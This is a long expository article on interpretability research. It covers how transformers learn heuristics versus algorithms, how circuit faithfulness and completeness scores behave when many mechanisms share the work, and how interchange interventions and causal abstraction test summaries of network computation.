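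Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, with noise added to make the networks robust to their own errors. The result depended on how many past positions a network received. With 100 positions, probes recovered about 99.8% of the variance in the orbit's shape and about 90% in the force. With only the last two, they recovered 99.9% for the force and about 90% for the shape. The networks given 100 positions seem to fit an ellipse to the orbit, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did, while those given two seem to calculate the force.

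Changing a single condition in the experiment changed which compact description the network learned. The network with the longer context also made better predictions, so prediction accuracy did not favor Newton's method. However, Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes and did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so their networks might also fail to apply the force to new tasks.

### Skills in order of use

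*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests why a language model would acquire many separate mechanisms. The paper proposes that a model's knowledge consists of discrete skills, or quanta, which the model either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently used ones first. If frequency of use follows a power law, the average loss should fall smoothly as models and datasets grow, even though the model learns each skill suddenly.

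*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adds that a model must see a minimum number of different tokens that use a skill to learn it, and that repeating the same text doesn't count toward that minimum. Suppose the text uses skill number k once in every 2k² tokens, and a model needs 100 examples of each skill. Two million tokens then contain enough examples for the first 100 skills, and 200 million contain enough for the first 1,000, so the model needs 100 times as much text to learn ten times as many skills.

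Michaud and colleagues confirmed the predicted scaling on toy datasets. For language models, they grouped predictions into skills automatically and found tentative evidence that the skills' frequencies roughly followed the expected power law. But *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that their model usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. Frequency also isn't the only influence on the order in which skills are learned. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a study of language-model checkpoints in which models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

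The hypothesis explains why a network would learn many skills, but not whether each skill is a heuristic or an algorithm. Networks may learn heuristics first because heuristics are useful more often, though nobody has tested this for arithmetic. A rule about last digits helps with dates and prices as well as sums, while a complete procedure for addition helps only with sums.

It is also uncertain how much grokking occurs in language models. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) looks for the change from memorisation to generalisation during pretraining, without using a test set. The heuristics in Pythia-6.9B developed gradually, but an average can hide sudden changes. The 2026 paper on quantized units cites another study that split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs hidden by the overall average. Pearce and colleagues conjecture that the largest models may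 be grokking many things at different speeds.

### Which conditions have researchers varied?

Coverage of the data has the clearest effect in small networks. Nanda and colleagues varied both the modulus and the share of pairs used for training.

| Modulus | Training pairs | Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 30% (about 840) | 1 | Never handles unseen pairs |
| 53 | 30% (about 840) | 5 | Grokking |
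| 113 | 10% or 20% (about 1,300 or 2,600) | 1 | No grokking in 40,000 passes |
| 113 | 30% to 50% (about 3,800 to 6,400) | 1 | Grokking |
| 113 | 60% or more (at least 7,700) | 1 | Handles unseen pairs from the start |
| 401 | 5% or 10% (about 8,000 or 16,000) | 1 | Never handles unseen pairs |
| 401 | 20% (about 32,000) | 1 | Handles unseen pairs from the start |

Neither the number of training pairs nor their share of all possible pairs determines the result alone. About 3,800 pairs were enough at modulus 113, while 16,000 were too few at 401. A 20% share failed at 113 but worked at 401. Training also doesn't have to repeat examples. A small transformer learned to add five-digit numbers from a constant supply of new examples, and grokking appeared only when Nanda and colleagues restricted it to 700 examples. They did not work out how that network adds, so it may not use a compact algorithm.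 The studies of arithmetic in language models examined finished models and did not vary the number of sums in the training text.

The effect of the number of competing tasks is harder to assess. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained transformers on several variants of Othello at once, and their performance fell by only about 0.5%. Probes could still read the board for each variant, though less accurately than in networks trained on one game. But these games have much more in common than the tasks of a language model, and the comparison did not measure whether the mixture produced more heuristics. Othello-GPT and a network with the GPT-2-XL architecture that Zhou and colleagues trained only on addition are both evidence that a single task is not enough to ensure a compact algorithm. The addition network did not develop strong short-period waves.

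Regularisation, which includes methods such as weight decay and dropout, determines whether the small networks memorise or learn an algorithm. Its effect on heuristics is unknown. Vafa and colleagues used weight decay of 0.1, a tenth of the value for the modular addition network, and still found no sign of Newton's law. But their network saw so many orbits that it could hardly have memorised them, so weight decay had no large memorised table to remove. A set of heuristics that works on new inputs may also need only fairly small weights, in which case weight decay would put less pressure on the network to replace it, though this is conjecture.

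A larger network could be either more or less likely to learn a single algorithm. The 2024 Othello post suggests that a network with 25 million parameters is too large for the game and has room for many heuristics, while a smaller one might have to learn a real algorithm. The post proposes testing this by training networks of different sizes. Singh and colleagues cite work that found a linear representation of the board even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head, but finding this representation doesn't show which rules the network used to compute it. Pearce and colleagues found that grokking depends on model size, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats the question as a race between memorisation and generalisation. The language models Llama 3 8B and 70B had the same kinds of heuristics, though they differ in more than size.

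The remaining possible explanation is that training rewards rough answers. A language model that assigns equal probability to 1,000 numbers has a loss of 6.9 on the correct one. Rules that narrow the choice to ten reduce the loss to 2.3, so two thirds of the possible improvement comes before the model can give an exact answer. If sums are rare in the text, the last third may reduce the overall loss less than improving at something more common. The modular addition network has the same kind of loss, but it has no simple rules for narrowing the choice and is trained on no other task.

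No experiment described here has removed the reward for rough answers while keeping everything else the same. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) comes closest. It trained an Othello network "myopically", so that its calculations at one move earned no credit for helping with later moves. Probes found a much weaker representation of the board in this network. But the network also trained less stably and predicted moves less well, so the weaker representation could result from poorer learning in general.

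A more direct experiment would train one architecture on ordinary addition and mix in increasing amounts of other text, while keeping the number of sums constant. Researchers could repeat it with different amounts of weight decay and check each time whether one formula describes the important neurons.

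## What do faithfulness and completeness scores show when many mechanisms share the work?

Nikankin and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 0.96 for their arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B and concluded that it accounts for 96% of the model's performance. That conclusion would be fairly safe if every part of the mechanism were essential, because a circuit with a missing part would fail. But if many heuristics contribute to each answer, a circuit can leave out a large share of them and still answer correctly. A high score then shows that the circuit contains enough heuristics to answer correctly, but not that it contains all of them.

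### Twenty votes against twelve

Suppose 20 heuristics each add 1 to the logit of the right answer, and a rival answer always has a logit of 12. The full model gives the right answer with a lead of 8. If ablation set the contributions of any seven heuristics to zero, the other 13 would still give the right answer, with a lead of 1.

Judged by accuracy, a circuit of 13 heuristics is 100% faithful. Researchers more often use logits. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define the faithfulness of a circuit C to a model M as

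f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the lead of the right answer over a wrong one, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. In the example, the lead is 1 for the circuit, 8 for the full model and −12 for the empty one, so f = 13/20, or 65%. Without the correction for the empty model, the score would be 1/8, or 12.5%.

There are 77,520 ways to choose 13 heuristics out of 20, and the resulting circuits all have the same scores. Two of these circuits can share as few as six heuristics. Two teams could therefore both measure correctly and still publish very different circuits for the same behaviour, each with perfect accuracy.

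### Mary, John and three criteria

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed stricter criteria in *Interpretability in the Wild*, after finding a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They studied how the model completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the other name.

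The circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this information to turn the attention of the final heads away from "John", and the final heads copy the remaining name to the output. If F(C) is the average lead when everything outside circuit C is ablated, the criteria are:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit, where "\ K" means "without K".
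- Minimality: for every component v in the circuit, there should be a set K of other components for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the need for completeness with a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one of them. Either circuit alone is perfectly faithful. But if researchers remove one circuit's components from both that circuit and the full model, nothing is left of the circuit, while the full model still works because it has the other one.

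The 26 heads had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, which is 13% of the full model's lead of 3.56, so they reproduced 87% of it. A simpler circuit scored better, with a gap of only 0.1, although it omitted the heads that push against the right name and the backup heads, which take over copying when the usual heads are ablated. Its omissions became obvious when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or all the heads with one role, from both the simpler circuit and the full model. The full model then did much better than the circuit.

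### Removing the same heuristics from both

The same test reveals the missing votes in the example. If researchers remove seven of the circuit's 13 heuristics from both the circuit and the full model, the circuit has 6 votes left and fails, while the full model has 13 left and succeeds. Removing two to seven heuristics has this effect. Removing one leaves the circuit tied with the rival, and removing eight leaves the full model tied with it.

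This works only if F measures accuracy. In logits, the circuit's lead is 7 smaller than the full model's both before the removal (1 against 8) and after it (−6 against 1). When votes add up without interacting, removing the same ones lowers both leads by the same amount, so the completeness score equals the faithfulness gap. With logits, the test therefore adds information mainly about components that interact, such as backup heads.

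*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes AND, OR and ADDER gates inside circuits. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and each input to an ADDER contributes its own share. The 20 heuristics form an ADDER for the logit. The final answer needs at least 13 of them, no matter which, so for the answer they form neither an AND gate nor an OR gate.

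Minimality does not help to choose between the 13 heuristics and the full 20. Each of the 13 is necessary, because losing one produces a tie. Removing any single heuristic from the full 20 changes nothing, so a test that removed one at a time would wrongly count all 20 as unnecessary. The criterion avoids this error by first removing a set K of other heuristics. If K contains seven heuristics, each of the remaining 13 matters, so the full set passes too.

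Completeness is the most informative of the three criteria and the hardest to test, because there are so many subsets to check. A circuit of 13 heuristics has 8,192 subsets, and for a set of 3,200 neurons the number is 964 digits long. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, groups of heads with the same role, and subsets that a search built one component at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The random subsets and the groups produced small gaps, but the search found a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original lead. Most of the subsets it found mixed heads with different roles and had no obvious meaning. The best-known circuit in a language model is therefore incomplete, which random sampling would not have revealed.

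### How the ablation changes the score

*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that measuring a circuit's score involves removing everything outside it. The method of removal can change the score considerably. A neuron for even results is active on about half of all sums, so its average activation still gives even numbers about half a vote. If all 20 heuristics in the example behaved this way, mean ablation would leave half a vote for each one outside the circuit. A circuit of five heuristics would then be enough for the right answer, because its 5 full votes and the 15 half votes outside it add up to 12.5. With zero ablation, the circuit would need 13 heuristics.

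*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six such choices, including which activations to replace, what to replace them with and at which tokens. No two of the seven earlier studies it compares made the same six choices. The paper then measures the indirect-object circuit again, changing details of the procedure that had produced the 87% score.

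| Change to the procedure | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole heads | Higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use activations from a sentence with other names instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at every token instead of only where the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Use more sentences to calculate the averages | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average the percentages | Higher |

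The last change can greatly alter the score. Suppose the full model has leads of 1 and 7 on two sentences, and the circuit has leads of 2 and 5. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's gives 3.5/4, or 87.5%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence gives 200% and 71%, which average 136%.

Scores also varied widely around the average from sentence to sentence. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few sentences scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's lead is close to zero. Scores were consistently higher when the right name came second in the first clause. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found similar variation in automatically discovered circuits with 5% of GPT-2's connections. One circuit scored −0.12 on sentences with one order of names and 0.20 on those with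 the other. A circuit discovered on sentences with three people scored −0.85 on three-person sentences.

Even researchers who know the true mechanism still have to choose which ablation to use. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that had been compiled from a program instead of trained. At each position, it calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. One of its connections supplies only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Replacing that signal with the one from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems to be outside the circuit, but setting the signal to zero breaks the calculation, which makes the connection seem to be inside. Three automatic search methods had appeared to miss part of the correct circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once the reference circuit was defined using the same kind of ablation as the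 search.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task. Zero ablation tests whether a circuit can output a name at all and whether it can pick the right one. Mean ablation tests only whether it can pick the right name, because the average activations already contain the information that a name comes next.

### Comparison with random circuits

A score of 87% is easier to interpret if researchers know how other circuits would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests based on such comparisons. Three of the tests are deliberately strict:

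- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full model as the reverse.
- Independence: after the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing one that the researchers added at random.

Two circuits in compiled transformers passed all three tests. Of four circuits found in trained transformers, two came from very small models. The one for continuing repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, and the one for completing the documentation of Python functions passed only minimality. The other two, the indirect-object circuit and a GPT-2 circuit for completing "The war lasted from the year 1673 to the year 16" with a later year, failed all three. Removing about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object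 circuit, or 50% of those in the year circuit, caused little loss of faithfulness.

A circuit taken from a bag of heuristics would probably fail the independence test unless it contained nearly all of them, because the heuristics left out would still favour the right answer. Failure would show that the circuit was incomplete, but not that the heuristics in it were unimportant.

Shi and colleagues also compared the discovered circuits with random ones. Even random circuits with 90% of GPT-2's connections were usually less faithful than the indirect-object circuit or the year circuit. A mechanism made of independent votes should withstand random removal better. If each component has an 80% chance of being in a random circuit, the circuit will contain at least 13 of the 20 heuristics about 97% of the time, but it will contain every step of a 20-step procedure only about 1% of the time. The low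 faithfulness of large random circuits therefore suggests that many parts of these two mechanisms depend on each other. Shi and colleagues didn't test an arithmetic circuit, where this comparison would be especially useful.

Removing a circuit was a less reliable test than keeping it. For both GPT-2 circuits, replacing all the model's activations with those from an altered prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. Zero ablation did not produce this odd result. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality. Similarly, in the voting example, removing any nine heuristics makes the model fail, so a circuit of nine could appear to contain the whole mechanism.

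### One number for all circuit sizes

Choosing a circuit's size is partly arbitrary, so Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits with 0.1% to 100% of a model's connections and combine the results. If k is the share of connections in the circuit, their two measures are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task well. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is best at 0 and penalises any difference from the full model, including better performance. The difference matters because f can exceed 1. On the indirect-object task, one method had a CPR of 3.20 for the language model Gemma 2 2B, since its circuits could leave out components that opposed the right name. Such circuits perform better than the model but describe it less accurately.

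Mueller and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, written in six ways. The model got 96% of additions and 88% of subtractions right. The best overall method estimates each connection's effect from gradients, which measure how a small change in an activation would affect the output. Here are its results and those of two alternatives.

| Method | CPR, addition | CMD, addition | CPR, subtraction | CMD, subtraction |
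|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.03 | 0.00 |
| A simpler gradient estimate | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Random connections | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

In the second row, CPR is not close to 1 even though the circuits used for CMD almost match the model at every size, because the two measures use different circuits. Researchers build the CPR circuits by adding the connections with the highest estimated benefit first, and the CMD circuits by starting with the largest estimated effects in either direction. Connections that appear harmful can therefore be important for reproducing what the model does.

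The results for random connections are evidence against a purely additive account. If every connection contributed independently, a random half of them would recover about half the lead, and both measures would be about 0.5. The calculation instead gives 0.25 and 0.75 if random circuits recover nothing until they contain more than half of the connections. The contributions seem to depend on earlier steps, such as the attention heads that bring the two numbers to the final position.

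A CMD of 0.00 is impressive, but it gives little information about very small circuits. Half of the range of k covers circuits with more than half of the model's connections, and circuits that large don't explain much. A method's score would still round to 0.00 if its circuits recovered nothing at 0.2% of connections and everything from 0.5% upwards, so the curve itself is more useful. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) found that a small part of a model, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce its most likely outputs. Reproducing the rest of the probabilities takes many more components, so the size of a circuit also depends on how much of the output it has to match.

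Mueller and colleagues did not include a completeness score for the language models because they consider it impossible to calculate in practice without knowing the true circuit. Instead, they trained a small transformer to use a known circuit for the indirect-object task and tested how well each method separated the circuit's connections from the others. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Patching every connection in turn scored 0.28, and the best gradient estimate scored 0.81. The patching experiment used fewer examples, which may explain part of the difference. Mueller and colleagues also point out that the effects of single ablations may not predict the effect of ablating several connections at once, as in the voting example, where no single ablation changes the answer.

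Better search methods can reduce some of the noise. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and discarding components with unstable estimated contributions both worked particularly well in a competition based on the benchmark. Neither approach tests for completeness.

### Graph scores with a similar name

Ameisen and colleagues also use the word "completeness" for attribution graphs, but their score involves no ablation. Besides features, these graphs contain error nodes, which stand for the part of the model's activity that the features fail to reconstruct. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The stricter replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that runs from the prompt's tokens through features, rather than starting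 at an error node.

Suppose a chain has three steps, and each step gets 80% of its input from the step before and 20% from an error node. The completeness score is 0.80, because features and tokens supply 80% of every input. The replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51, because only that share of the influence on the output comes from the original tokens. With the same error share at each step, a longer chain would have a lower replacement score.

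An 18-layer test model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The graph for this prompt had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A graph built from features that each write to a single layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. Researchers usually remove most of the nodes to make a graph readable, and the removed nodes count as errors. For a prompt about an acronym, the completeness score fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

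A graph can produce the right answer even when its features alone could not. If features supply 11 of the 20 votes in the example and error nodes supply the other nine, the features alone would lose to the rival by one vote. Both scores also ignore the sign of an influence, so a feature that opposes the answer can raise them as much as one that supports it.

Ameisen and colleagues separately test whether the model responds to changes as a graph predicts. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change and much worse several layers later. They also caution against requiring every mechanism to be necessary, since a mechanism can be important even when others working in parallel could produce the same output.

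### What the 0.96 measures

The score of 0.96 for arithmetic comes from a formula with the same form as f, but it replaces the lead with the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit. This change makes a large difference in the voting example.

| Heuristics kept | Right answer wins | Score from the lead | Score from the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | yes | 100% | 100% |
| 13 | yes | 65% | 100% |
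| 11 | no | 55% | 92% |
| 6 | no | 30% | 50% |

The ratio is at its maximum whenever the right answer scores highest, and it stays high when the right answer falls just short. An average of 0.96 could therefore come from a circuit that is right on most prompts and wrong by a large margin on a few, or from one that is wrong by a small margin on every prompt. Nikankin and colleagues use the ratio as a proxy for accuracy, so reporting the circuit's accuracy as well would remove this ambiguity.

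Another weakness is that adding the same amount to every logit changes the ratio without changing any of the probabilities. For example, logits of 9 for the right answer and 10 for the top answer give a ratio of 0.90, but adding 10 to both gives 0.95. Part of the difference between two circuits' scores could therefore come from the general level of their logits.

The experiment also made the circuit's task easier than arithmetic as a whole. The replacement activations were averages over arithmetic prompts, so they could still supply anything those prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a number. The model had answered every test prompt correctly, so the score doesn't show whether the circuit also accounts for the model's mistakes.

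For the smaller circuits of selected neurons, the baseline can also inflate the score. Naganna and colleagues, for example, keep all the attention heads and early layers intact, but their score of 0 corresponds to ablating those too. Suppose the ratio is 0.5 with everything ablated, 0.8 with the heads and early layers restored, and 0.95 with the selected neurons also restored. The formula gives 0.45/0.5, or 90%, but the neurons themselves recovered only 0.15 of the remaining 0.2, or 75%. Naganna and colleagues also compare the selected neurons with random ones, which partly addresses this problem.

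The high scores, together with the experiments that removed heuristics, are good evidence that the arithmetic circuit's components matter. But the 3,200 important neurons are better read as enough for a high score than as all the neurons that help with addition. Similarly, the 13 heuristics in the example are enough, but seven others also contribute.

### What a useful report would contain

A more informative report on the addition neurons in Llama 3 8B would start by plotting accuracy and the right answer's lead over other answers, instead of giving one score. The plot would cover perhaps 10 neurons per layer up to all 14,336, with enough small circuits to show where each curve begins to rise. If accuracy levels off at 200 neurons while the lead keeps growing up to 1,000, many of the additional neurons probably strengthen the right answer without being needed to produce it. The plot should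 also include a baseline with no selected neurons and everything else intact, so that the attention heads' contribution isn't attributed to the neurons.

Researchers would repeat the measurements with at least two kinds of ablation, such as replacing activations with their averages and replacing them with activations from another sum. A circuit that works only with averages may depend on the partial votes that averages leave behind. Researchers would also compare each curve with those of random circuits of the same size.

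They would also remove the same neurons from the circuit and the full model and report how both perform. The removed sets should include random neurons, all the neurons for one heuristic, and sets found by searching for the largest difference in performance between the two. If the full model still performs well after removals that make the circuit fail, the circuit is missing heuristics, and the size of the difference gives some idea of how many.

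Finally, the results need to cover individual prompts, including those the model gets wrong. The share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give the same answer, right or wrong, would be easier to interpret than an average ratio. Researchers could also report the median lead and the lead on the worst tenth of prompts, separately for small and large sums and for sums with and without a carry. If a circuit reproduces 158 for "226 − 68 =" but not the model's errors on similar problems, it probably lacks some of the mechanisms that decide close cases.

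## How can hundreds of heuristics be summarised, and how is a summary tested?

A good summary of a model's heuristics has to be far shorter than a full table of neuron activations, but still include whatever decides the answer. For Llama 3 8B, a table with the activation of every important addition neuron for every pair of numbers up to 300 would have about 290 million entries. Even if every entry were correct, nobody could use the table to explain why the model answers 68 + 84 with 152. The statement "the model adds the two numbers" is short enough to use, and it predicts the model's answer to 97% of the additions that Nikankin and colleagues tested. But it doesn't describe a mechanism or help predict which sums the model will get wrong.

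### Sorting neurons into families

Nikankin and colleagues shortened the list of heuristics by grouping neurons by type of rule. To test whether a neuron matched a rule, they compared the prompts that fit the rule with an equal number of prompts that activated the neuron most strongly. They counted an overlap of at least 60% as a match, which left 9% of the neurons for each operation (288 of 3,200) without a label.

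A neuron can meet the threshold for matching a rule and still differ from it on many prompts. The rule "the result is between 150 and 180" covers about 4,200 subtractions. If a neuron only just meets the threshold, about 2,520 of its 4,200 strongest prompts satisfy the rule and the other 1,680 don't. Another 1,680 prompts satisfy the rule but aren't among the neuron's strongest. The label also omits how strongly the neuron responds, which can determine the model's answer when the leading candidates have similar scores.

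The names of the heuristic types make a short summary, but a reader can't work out an answer from them without also knowing each neuron's interval or remainder and how strongly the neuron affects the answer. Adding these details makes the summary almost as long as the original list.

Researchers could measure how much the labels leave out by replacing each neuron's activation with one fixed value when its rule applies and another when it doesn't. If the model still added correctly, the labels would contain most of what matters. Nanda and colleagues passed a similar test when they replaced 433 neurons with formulas and the model's loss rose by only 3%. The ablation experiments on heuristics instead tested whether the labels pick out neurons that matter for a given prompt.

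The 288 neurons without a label would need a separate test, because they are also among the most important 1.5% in their layers. Replacing their activations with their average values would show how much of the model's accuracy depends on them.

### Merging the features of an attribution graph

Attribution graphs have a similar problem, because several features in different layers often stand for nearly the same thing. In the graph for a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Texas" is a group of features, which Ameisen and colleagues call a supernode. To form these groups, a researcher reads the text on which each feature is active, merges features that have related meanings and similar roles, and adds up the connections between groups. The researcher can then intervene to suppress a whole group at once.

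Adding up the connections of grouped features can hide opposing effects. If one feature in a group raises the logit of the answer by 3 and another lowers it by 2, the group's connection to the answer is +1. A reader would think the group has a weak influence, although removing either feature alone would have a large effect. Grouping by hand also depends on judgement, so two researchers may divide the same graph differently.

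A program can instead cluster features by their connections, merging those that receive input from the same nodes and affect the same nodes. This takes less work and gives the same groups every time, but someone still has to choose how similar two features must be to be merged. The groups also depend on the prompt. Suppose one feature is active only for the number 36 and another is active for any number ending in 6. In the graph for 36 + 59, both might raise the scores of sums ending in 5, so the program would merge them. In the graph for 46 + 59, only the second would be active.

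One graph covers very little of a task. The graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku contains a lookup feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9. A complete table for last digits has 55 such pairs if order doesn't matter, and the graph contains evidence about only one of them. It is reasonable to guess that the model treats the other 54 the same way, but only graphs or experiments for other sums can confirm this. If the graphs differ, a summary of the task has to state which mechanism applies to which inputs.

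### Predicting answers and swapping partial results

The simplest test of a summary is to use it to predict the model's answers to new prompts. Predicting the correct answers is weak evidence for the summary, because anyone who assumes the model adds correctly would predict them too. In 1,000 additions, Llama 3 8B would make about 30 mistakes, and a summary that predicted the exact wrong number for half of them would pass a much harder test than one that predicted the 970 correct answers. Researchers also have to finalise the summary before they choose the prompts, because otherwise they can add a rule for every exception.

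Even perfect predictions do not show which intermediate steps a network takes. A network can compute 4 + 2 + 8 by adding 4 and 2 first or by adding 2 and 8 first, and the answer is 14 either way. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) tested such possibilities in a version of GPT-2 small fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes.

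An interchange intervention tests whether a network computes its answers the way a proposed algorithm does. The researcher runs the network on one input and replaces the part of its activations that is thought to hold an intermediate result with the same part from a run on another input. The researcher then compares the network's new answer with the one the algorithm would give if its intermediate result were swapped in the same way.

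Suppose the proposed algorithm adds the first two numbers and then the third. For 4 + 2 + 8, the partial sum is 6. For 3 + 9 + 7, it is 12 and the full sum is 19. If the researcher puts the second partial sum into the first calculation, the algorithm gives 12 + 8 = 20. A network that also answers 20 has passed the test. An answer of 19 would suggest that the replaced part holds the sum of all three numbers, and an answer of 14 that it holds nothing the network uses. (Pîslar and colleagues use the same two sums as an illustration but take 3 + 9 to be 11, so their result is 19.)

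Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree. Feucht and colleagues reported 96.6% on this measure for the shared sum in Llama 3.1 8B. Like them, Pîslar and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find the relevant part of the activations. They let the search use up to 256 of the 4,608 directions across the prompt's six tokens.

Up to layer 4 of 12, the researchers could swap each of the three numbers separately, so the network had not yet added any of them. At layer 11, they could swap only the complete sum. Between these layers, no partial sum passed the test for all inputs. The sum of the first two numbers did best, probably because the network has access to the first number when it processes the second, but not yet to the third.

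### Different algorithms for different inputs

An accuracy of 70% in such a test is hard to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether the algorithm is then mostly right or a misleading account of something else. They therefore let one summary contain several algorithms and assign each input to the one that fits it best.

1. For each algorithm, test swaps in both directions between all pairs of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, this takes 999,000 swaps.
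2. Give a pair a score of 1 if both swaps agree with the algorithm, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does.
3. Rank the inputs by how well they pair with the others. Add them to a group in this order, as long as the average score within the group stays above a chosen threshold.
4. Assign the largest group to its algorithm, remove those inputs and repeat the procedure with the rest.
5. Assign any remaining inputs to a trivial algorithm that adds all three numbers in one step.

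The trivial algorithm passes every swap test but explains nothing, so a summary's coverage is the share of inputs assigned to the other algorithms. A higher threshold makes the summary more accurate but usually reduces its coverage.

The benefit of combining algorithms depends on how much accuracy the researcher requires. At layer 7 of the addition network, combinations covered more inputs than any single algorithm when the accuracy threshold was between 90% and 100%. At 80%, combinations and single algorithms did equally well. A second experiment used logical expressions with only 64 possible inputs. At 100% accuracy, one combination covered 75% of the inputs, while the algorithms in it covered at most 50% each. Another covered 88%, while its algorithms each covered less than 50%. At 80%, each algorithm covered all the inputs on its own.

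The method is less strict than its predecessor. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) looked for the largest set of inputs on which an algorithm passed every swap, so a single failed swap between two inputs kept them out of the same set.

The high scores partly reflect how the method forms its groups. It uses the same swaps to assign inputs to groups and to measure each group's accuracy, so some inputs may be in a group by chance. The scores also leave out swaps between inputs in different groups. A fairer test would form the groups with one set of swaps and measure their accuracy with another.

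Describing how the inputs are divided among algorithms can also take a lot of space. Pîslar and colleagues illustrate such a division with a simple rule, in which the network uses one algorithm if the first number is at most 3, another if it is 4 to 6, and a third if it is larger. But their procedure returns a list of inputs rather than a rule. Recording which of three algorithms applies to each of 1,000 inputs can take almost 1,600 bits, unless a person can state what the inputs in each group have in common. Without such a rule, the summary also can't be used to predict which algorithm the network will use for a new input.

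To apply the method to Llama 3 8B, researchers would have to invent candidate algorithms. They would also have to sample the inputs, because the 90,601 additions of numbers up to 300 form about 4 billion pairs. The method might still be useful for questions with a few clear alternatives, such as whether the model computes sums with a carry differently from other sums.

### When any algorithm fits any network

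Interchange interventions depend on a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search uses a linear map, which in effect describes the same activations along different axes. But causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, doesn't require the map to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it.

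The theorem has five assumptions. First, the possible inputs must be countable, as all finite texts are. Second, different inputs must produce different activations at every layer. Third, every layer must have some activations that lead to each possible output. Fourth, the network must be large enough to match the order of the algorithm's steps. Fifth, the network must solve the task. Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for language models, though they mention settings in which the second or third fails.

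To see why the theorem holds, suppose a network adds 4 + 2 + 8 without ever calculating 4 + 2. Its activations for this input still differ from those for every other input, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input, do the addition itself and write 6 into a slot for the partial sum. When a researcher replaces this 6 with the 12 from 3 + 9 + 7, the map converts the result into activations that make the network answer 20. The assumptions guarantee that such activations exist, so the swap succeeds.

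Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps for Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using the indirect-object task of choosing between two names. A non-linear map with eight layers reached almost 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the non-linear map fitted the model almost perfectly throughout training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model.

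The maps did much worse on names that were absent from their training data. Testing on unseen names is therefore useful for distinguishing a real match from a map that has memorised the inputs, and Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should have a central role in such tests. They recommend a linear map when there is reason to believe that the model represents the relevant quantity linearly, but admit that they cannot justify this choice formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

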